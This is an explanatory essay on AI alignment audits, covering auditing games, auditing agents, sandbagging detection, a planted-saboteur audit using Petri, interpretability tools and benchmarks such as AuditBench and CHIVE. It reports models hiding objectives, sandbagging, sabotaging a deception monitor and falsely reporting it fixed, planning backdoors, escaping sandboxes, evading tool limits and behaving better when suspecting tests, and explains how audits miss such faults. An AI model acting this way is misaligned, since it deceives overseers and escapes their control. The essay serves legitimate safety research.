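Four teams of researchers received the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After the teams had explored freely, the red team showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. When the teams asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening of a "hidden scratchpad" and let the model continue, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Some teams also searched through SAE features.

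Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no training data. The others made their breakthrough when they found the few documents about reward-model errors, because they could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

The game largely tested whether auditors could find an objective that was described in the training data, and a real model's faults may not be described there. When Anthropic published the study, a reader objected that much of it might not hold if a model picked up a hidden aim during reinforcement learning instead. One of the researchers replied that, for all the techniques they had tried, it was plausibly quite important that the training data openly discussed AI systems with this objective.

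### Giving the same game to an agent

Four teams are a tiny sample, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer, whereas an AI system can play any number of times from the same starting point. Anthropic built three auditing agents, which it presented in July 2025, partly for this reason and partly because every new model needs an audit and audits take up a lot of researchers' time.

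The *investigator agent* played the game that the human teams had played. It could chat with the target model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic reports that it solved the game in 13% of single runs under realistic conditions. (VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10 to 13%.)

A typical failure was fixating on an early hypothesis. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, in ways that a person wouldn't. Boyer (2025) adds, in reading-group notes titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that the agents often didn't page through the results their tools returned and that a single run took three to eight hours.

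People did much better. All three human teams with training data won, and if each had had only a 13% chance, the odds of that would be about 1 in 450. The comparison is rough because it sets a team of researchers against a single run of an agent. It may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it. Its researchers took measures against overfitting but warn that the result may be unrepresentative.

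### What pooling adds

Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. How good that is depends on the number of runs in the pool. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

| Runs | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
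| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 75% |

Each pool contained ten reports, according to Boyer's unofficial notes. If that number is right, about three quarters of the pools included a correct report, but the outer agent gave the right answer in only 42% of cases. A perfect judge would have done about as well with four runs instead of ten.

The 13% success rate comes from a single game, so it already reflects any blind spots that all the runs share. Ten fresh runs with the same set-up should therefore still contain a correct report 75% of the time, and shared blind spots don't explain the shortfall. They would matter if the 13% were an average over many games, some easy and some impossible.

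The more likely problem is recognising the right report. The formula counts a success whenever any report is right, but the outer agent may have one correct report and nine wrong ones, with no easy way to tell them apart. For example, an outer agent that accepted an answer only when at least two of ten reports gave it would succeed 38% of the time, assuming that the wrong reports never agreed with each other.

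Pooling can also help in a way the formula leaves out, because the outer agent can combine clues from failed runs, such as a suspicious document or an odd reply. Some of the 42% may therefore come from pools in which no single report was right. If so, the outer agent overlooked even more of the correct reports.

Ten runs of three to eight hours take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, compared with 90 minutes for the fastest human team, although the runs can all finish on the same day. On this game, the agents of mid-2025 offered no improvement over a skilled auditor who was free to do the job. Their advantage was that Anthropic could start as many of them as it liked. Newer models probably handle long investigations better, and researchers now have more hidden behaviours to test them on, including those planted in the 56 AuditBench models (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

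### Behaviours that the agents missed

Anthropic's *evaluation agent* tests for a behaviour that a person describes, rather than searching for unknown problems. It designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows the behaviour. A run counts as a success if the test distinguishes a model with the behaviour from one without it, and 88% of runs succeeded.

The targets were ten models whose *system prompts*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told them to behave in a particular way, such as deferring too much to the user. VentureBeat reports five runs per model, which makes 50 runs. The agent succeeded in 44. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, and Boyer names three: self-promotion, writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face, and deliberately doing poor research. If all six failures involved these three, the agent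 succeeded in nine of 15 runs on them and in every run on the other seven.

The *breadth-first red-teaming agent* has the harder job of finding a behaviour that nobody has described to it. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours and struggled with the same ones as the evaluation agent. According to Boyer, the agent tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and the 60 most worrying conversations were then assessed. A person still has to review the output, because such a broad search produces many transcripts that only look worrying.

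This test was easier than finding a hidden behaviour trained into a model, because the planted behaviours were written in the system prompt. Boyer notes that the agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover them, which it couldn't do with a trained-in behaviour. The figure of seven out of ten also doesn't account for false alarms. An agent that reported every possible fault in every model would find all ten behaviours, but its reports would be useless.

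The behaviors that auditing agents miss matter more than the share they find. A model that does poor research on purpose, or writes code that does nothing more than pass the tests, seems to be doing its job. An auditor has to notice that the work is worse than it could have been, and no single sentence in the transcript shows this.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

*Sandbagging* means concealing one's true abilities. It is a particular concern in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails such a test on purpose may be released with fewer safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which human auditors tried to detect sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led the work. The results don't directly measure how well agents perform, but they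 show how hard the task is with the kinds of access that agents usually have.

The red team prepared three benign models and two sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise a sandbagger's score by at least ten percentage points on one or more tests, proving that the model already had the ability. The red team could also give any of the five models odd habits as distractions, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team received all five models with their test results, plus a weaker model that it knew to be harmless.

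In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three benign models. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with having no skill at the task, and does not show that the team's methods were worse than guessing.

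The black-box methods failed because the red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model, so they made the mistakes that a weaker model would make. This went further than simply instructing a model to do badly and training on the results. The red team found that imitating the weaker model's probabilities for each possible answer also helped. In an earlier practice game, in which the red team made only a token effort, black-box methods had mostly worked.

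The probes gave the blue team evidence that the transcripts did not, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But they also reacted to the distracting habits of benign models, and the team had no good way to tell which signals to trust.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a jump in the score did not prove sandbagging. In the end, the blue team classified two of five models correctly.

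Taylor and colleagues distinguish removing sandbagging from detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could give every model the demonstration, without finding out which ones were sandbagging. They also caution that passwords may produce sandbagging that is unusually easy to remove. A model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to fix.

The first phase is more relevant to auditing agents. The evaluation and red-teaming agents work mainly by talking to a model and reading its replies. They can hold many more conversations than a person can, but this is unlikely to help much if the replies in each conversation look like those of an honest, weaker model.

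### Testing the audit that Anthropic uses

The games so far tested methods in isolation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, early 2026) tested a light version of the procedure that Anthropic uses on its own models before release. The procedure relies on *Petri*, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes as a way to quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy. Petri takes a set of short written instructions and holds a simulated conversation with the target model for each one. It then scores the transcripts on many kinds of behaviour and writes a summary report.

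Treutlein and colleagues trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems. They instructed a model to sabotage its work, deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained on the rest. For two saboteurs, the instruction was to sabotage subtly, and for the third it was to do as much damage as possible. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work. They were *overt*, meaning they had not been trained to evade an audit. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deception. It replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and said the service was fixed.

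Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two benign models, and he identified all five correctly. He gave the saboteurs a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us" and put the chance below 50% for both benign models.

Petri alone exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its summary report did not flag sabotage, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but combining thousands of results obscured it. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour while the rest score 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The benign models were also more erratic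 than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which raised the scores against which the saboteurs were compared. Compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have been exposed by Petri's scores alone.

Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Software could probably do much of this, for example by putting the worst transcripts at the top of the report. He also had to decide what not to count. One benign model had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and he lowered his suspicion only because he could not substantiate any more clear cases of sabotage.

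This experiment is the best evidence that a person and an auditing agent can usefully divide the work, but it did not measure uplift because it had no comparison with a person working for two hours without Petri. Bowman could hardly have held 2,100 conversations in that time without it, but a skilled auditor might not have needed so many.

This audit succeeded, but Bowman missed some evidence during the game. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteurs continued with a plan to insert backdoors into Anthropic's systems. Treutlein and colleagues also list harder cases they did not test, including models that hide their aims and models that notice when they are being tested.

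### Audits of real models before release

Anthropic first put its agents to real use in 2025, on Claude Opus 4. The red-teaming agent found several behaviours that appear in the Claude 4 *system card*, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. One was the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency of long conversations to drift into effusive spiritual talk. The investigator agent found other notable behaviours, and the evaluation agent built several complex tests that Anthropic later used.

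It is hard to say whether the agents found anything that people would have missed, because researchers were auditing the same model at the same time, and crediting an agent with a discovery would require knowing who noticed the behaviour first. There is better evidence that agents miss behaviours people already know about. According to Boyer's notes, the investigator discovered that production models were willing to generate harmful content, but failed to discover subtler behaviours such as blackmail or taking too much initiative.

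In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran some of their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Three outside bodies, AISI, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. But most of the public information about auditing agents in release decisions is about Anthropic.

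By 2026 the agents' work had become routine there. According to the third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an investigator model ran 2,300 sessions with Claude Mythos Preview, based on about 1,150 scenarios. The investigator could write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, write the start of the target's answers, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scored the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

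People wrote the scenarios by hand, so they still decided where the agent would look. Anthropic also used other evidence, including reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of the model's use, and a review of its behaviour during training. *Section 4a* of the same summary concludes that, overall, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

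A few thousand sessions are also least likely to catch rare misbehaviour. If a model does something harmful in one session in 1,000, then 2,300 sessions have a 90% chance of including at least one case. At one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 21%. These figures assume that the judge never overlooks a case. A good scenario can improve the odds by provoking behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, but only if its author or the investigator model happens to choose the right circumstances.

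The success rate of real audits can't be measured because there is no known answer to check them against. Auditors who miss a fault write the same clean report they would write for a model without it. The only available substitute is the success rate in auditing games, where the secrets are planted and may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

These reports still influence decisions about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a severe fault pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this claim on the alignment assessment, which includes the automated audit, and on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that faults confined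 to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, and Anthropic has included a similar review by Claude in the alignment section of a system card.

### What happens after the audit

What an audit misses can still come to light if the model later behaves unexpectedly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low".

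More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

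Incidents like these are the closest thing a real audit has to an answer key, but they come late and cover only behaviour that someone noticed. They also can't reveal a secret like the one in Anthropic's first game, where the model's answers looked odd at worst and the reason for them stayed hidden.

Developers can turn a known incident into a test for the next model, and the scores then tend to improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

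This may be a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its transcripts can look just like those of a model that would behave well anyway, and holding more conversations of the same kind won't help an agent tell them apart. Besides testing, Anthropic uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and interpretability research, which might show whether the model's suspicion affects what it does.

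## Do auditing agents do better when they can read a model's internals?

A transcript sometimes contains no evidence an auditor can use, as the sandbagging game showed, so an obvious next step is to read the model's activations. The simplest way to test whether this helps an auditing agent is to compare the same agent's success rate with and without tools for reading activations. On models with planted secrets, the tools have helped in some cases, though usually less than simpler prompting tricks. A large test on behaviour that nobody planted found no benefit.

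### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

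Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations that had caught PRISM-4 doing it. They report that, when asked, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method uses conversations with the confessions edited out. The harsher one, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with each method of planting and hiding them produced 56 target models.

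In the first version of the benchmark, some KTO-trained models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. A language model found this flaw while scanning 11,060 transcripts of the investigations. The cause was a bug in the training data, so the researchers retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rates below come from the corrected version.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether any is right. The agent investigates each target 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is lenient, so the success rates are more useful for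 comparing tools than for estimating how often a real audit would succeed.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With *user sampling*, the target writes a message as if it were the user. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a *scaffolded* version, in which a second language model generates 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

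| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Plain and scaffolded prefilling give the agent the same kind of access to the target, but only scaffolded prefilling improves its results, by 16 points. This is because the scaffolding sends the target more inputs, and the agent doesn't have to write them all itself. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count what the tools return, so the agent sees far more of the target's behaviour than it would with plain prefilling.

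To show that a model's internals contributed anything, a white-box tool has to be compared with a black-box tool on the same budget. Suppose a new tool runs 100 prompts through the target, reads the activations, and raises the success rate from 35% with plain chat to 50%. Running 100 prompts and reading only the answers can achieve as much, so the gain alone wouldn't show that reading the activations helped.

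### What the white-box tools added

AuditBench has five white-box tools. One lists active SAE features, and another gives an activation oracle's descriptions of the activations in plain words. The *logit lens* translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they favour. The last two steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the way it behaves when a prefill invites it to confess. Their average effect depended on how the target had learned its secret:

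| Target learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | White-box average compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Milder | within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four groups, the five tools perform about as well as chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowers this average. The other four tools average about three points above chat alone, a small gain compared with the 16 to 22 points from scaffolding.

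Scaffolded text completion works much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on transcripts. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained groups, and its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% for the transcript-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's bad habit tends to write more of them when it continues raw text, so the tool is partly reproducing the training data. On the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

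Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which group is most like a future model with a real fault. A real fault may not appear in any training document, which was an objection to Anthropic's first game and is a reason to give the transcript-trained groups more weight. But even those models learned their behaviour from thousands of deliberate examples.

The design also limited what the agent could do with the internals. For the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle, it received a prepared report on the target's activations over 50 fixed prompts. It couldn't apply the SAE to a suspicious conversation of its own or choose the oracle's question. The results measure how well Haiku 4.5 uses such a report. An agent that could choose its own inputs and questions might do better, or it might just collect more noise.

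### Why good evidence doesn't always produce the right answer

Before running the agent, the researchers gave each tool's output to a language model to check whether the output contained evidence of the secret. Some tools passed this test but still didn't help the agent. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations for it.

The agent often leaves a good tool unused. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

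The agent also follows false leads. When steered towards honesty, targets often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating it. Petri's summaries had a similar effect, because they come largely from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, the agent caught excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it caught a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60 with chat alone.

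The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. For a model that hard-codes test results, the SAE returned a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knew about the hard-coding would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. The same failure occurs with black-box tools. The agent read Petri summaries that openly described a model becoming peppier as a conversation went on, and concluded that the model was sycophantic.

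The SAE's best result came with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, which listed features about AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. The SAE had shown an equally relevant feature for the hard-coding model, but that behaviour was probably harder to find because it appears only if someone sets an impossible programming problem and reads the code, whereas a question about AI policy is enough to bring out the bias against regulation. Even in the regulation case, the agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

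A stronger investigator might narrow this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Better judgement would help with all three problems, but not if the tool's output lacks the answer. That is harder to rule out with the newest tools, because their output always reads like an answer.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model. The question they give it has a row of placeholder tokens at the front, one for each activation they want to ask about. At each placeholder, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at an early layer:

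h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h, so activations from different sources have the same strength. An ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", follows the placeholders.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant has been told to use. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it has to reproduce up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations. This third kind needs no labels, so examples are plentiful. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

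Karvonen and colleagues got good early results when they tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built, including the one that denies knowing the user's gender. Other models in the set hint at a secret word they never say, or follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracles beat the earlier white-box methods on all three kinds of secret. They were right 21% of the time on the secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and 59% of the time on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, they also matched or beat the best black-box method, which was to have the model write a user message that begins "The secret is".

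These tests were easier than an audit in one respect. The researchers knew what kind of secret each model had, wrote two questions for each kind and kept the one that worked better on validation data. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know which question to ask.

A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the oracle is trained so heavily to reconstruct nearby text. If the target has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered the words and guessed the uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training target models on facts about invented people, then taking activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models named attributes such as the person's favourite food correctly about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. So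 they can recover a little information that isn't in the text.

Tests in 2026 on reasoning models were less encouraging. Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and others contained invented details. In one experiment, the target received either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary measurement missing, and the oracle was given activations from a phrase that was worded identically in both. If the oracle could read the target's state, its answers should have differed, but they almost never did. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that the oracles often guess, since their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

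*Natural-language autoencoders* get around the need for questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

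where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. In effect, a few paragraphs of English replace an SAE's list of features. The rebuilt activations capture 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so a private code would work just as well if the second model could decode it. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the first model for drifting too far from ordinary language. This makes the descriptions readable, but they still contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They read the descriptions with this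 in mind and confirm important findings by other means.

One such finding came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team used this idea to search the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

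### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

All the planted secrets share a weakness as tests. The training that plants a secret may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, and a tool that finds those traces may be no use on a model's natural faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that arose by itself. (Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so this is not a test by sceptics of the method.) Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

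1. Run a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a language model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent investigate each case with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a separate judge assess whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

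In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names had caused the error and renamed them "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in one of 30 responses, down from 26.

This is a considerable amount of automated research. The run on Gemma produced 1,408 investigations, and an investigation costs about $2 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. People did most of their work on the second step, because the language model's choices were dull and repetitive until the researchers had revised its instructions and examples many times. They don't treat the agent's explanations as true, since many are probably partly wrong, but anyone can check the measured effects of the edits by rerunning the edited prompts.

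These measurements provide the test cases for a second agent, the *predictor*. It sees the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The true cases are edits that changed it by at least 50 points, and the false ones are edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false cases are plausible because the investigating agent thought each of them worth testing.

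One version of the predictor has only the transcript. The others can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. This time the agent can choose which part of the transcript to examine and what to ask the oracle, which AuditBench didn't allow. The main predictor is Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

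| Predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call made no difference. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, and found nothing that helped.

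### Why the tools didn't help

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer in 8–16% of cases, depending on the tool, but the corrected answers and the new mistakes cancelled out. The autoencoder mostly made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

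In one of the successes, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's output suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't help.

In one failure, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's output kept mentioning famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had supplied the name itself and that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, the predictor had identified the source of the name and answered correctly.

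Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what is present but seldom what causes what. In the xqc case, it would have helped to know that Gemma took the name *because* it was the default. The researchers had a language model search the autoencoder's output for statements like this in 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, and it found them in three. Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

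This may also explain why the same kinds of tools succeed on planted secrets. A model trained to hide the word "moon" has something moon-related in its activations even when nobody has mentioned the moon. An auditor can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation without knowing what they cause. In the natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt along with hundreds of other things, and it is hard to tell which one matters.

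### Does the result apply to real audits?

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, and three of the paper's four authors work there. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to system cards. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. They also tend to discuss cases in which the tool's output was unusually specific, so the average case in CHIVE may understate how informative those outputs are. And they often make claims about what the model believed, which CHIVE doesn't measure.

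In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he never expected them to be most useful here, because every question in CHIVE can be answered by editing the prompt. He expects them to be more useful where such an experiment is impossible or very hard. One example is when a model avoids seriously harming someone only because it has silently recognised a test, since it's hard to build a realistic test in which a model could kill a person. Another is when a model knows its answer has a flaw that is too subtle for people to notice.

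Marks's second case is very close to the SmartVault, so this is a serious defence. But nobody can check a tool's answer in such cases either, so the reason to trust it would have to come from cases that people can check, such as CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and consider failure on simple causes a bad sign for harder ones, though not proof that the tools will fail there.

Karvonen and colleagues' warning about causal claims applies directly to system cards. Suppose a model gets around a permission check, and the tools suggest that it saw this as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it not seen the strategy as legitimate. That is a causal claim, though it is worded as a claim about belief, and the tools failed to reveal causes. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such claims should be treated as only suggestive until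 someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

Another defence is that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause, including the replies in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced their wording. Still, a list of guesses from a language model is easy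 to produce and would be a sensible baseline for any claim that a tool discovered something.

### Where reading the internals has helped

White-box agents get their strongest results by comparing a model with an earlier version of it. Minder and colleagues (2025) built an agent that receives the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on the same prompts. Subtracting removes most of what the two versions share, so the difference largely reflects the new training. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models.

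Karvonen and colleagues later gave the same agent an activation oracle. They tested it on models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. Half the training data was ordinary chat, to make the traces of fine-tuning fainter. The oracle did as well as the original method, which needed about 100 trial runs to tune, and both did slightly better than black-box approaches. The average score was 2 out of 5, which means the agent could name the subject of the fine-tuning but could not tell that anything was wrong with the model.

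This method is practical because developers nearly always have the earlier version of their own model. But a full round of training changes a model in many ways at once, and the difference between the two versions would reflect all of those changes. Kempf and colleagues (2026) also found simple language-model baselines competitive at comparing models, so the method's advantage over prompting may be smaller than it first seemed.

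Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the natural-language autoencoder also helped in Anthropic's original auditing game, where agents equipped with it found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed without the training data, whereas the one human team without that data had failed. This is real progress on a hard game, but the model's objective was planted, and looking for concepts that don't belong in the conversation works well in that setting.

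A different approach provides evidence that a model's internals contain more than a good reader can get from the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds another role, the *observer*, to a model that normally plays only the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do, and training rewards it only for correct answers. It shares the assistant's weights and has access to the same activations, so it needs no separate tool to interpret them.

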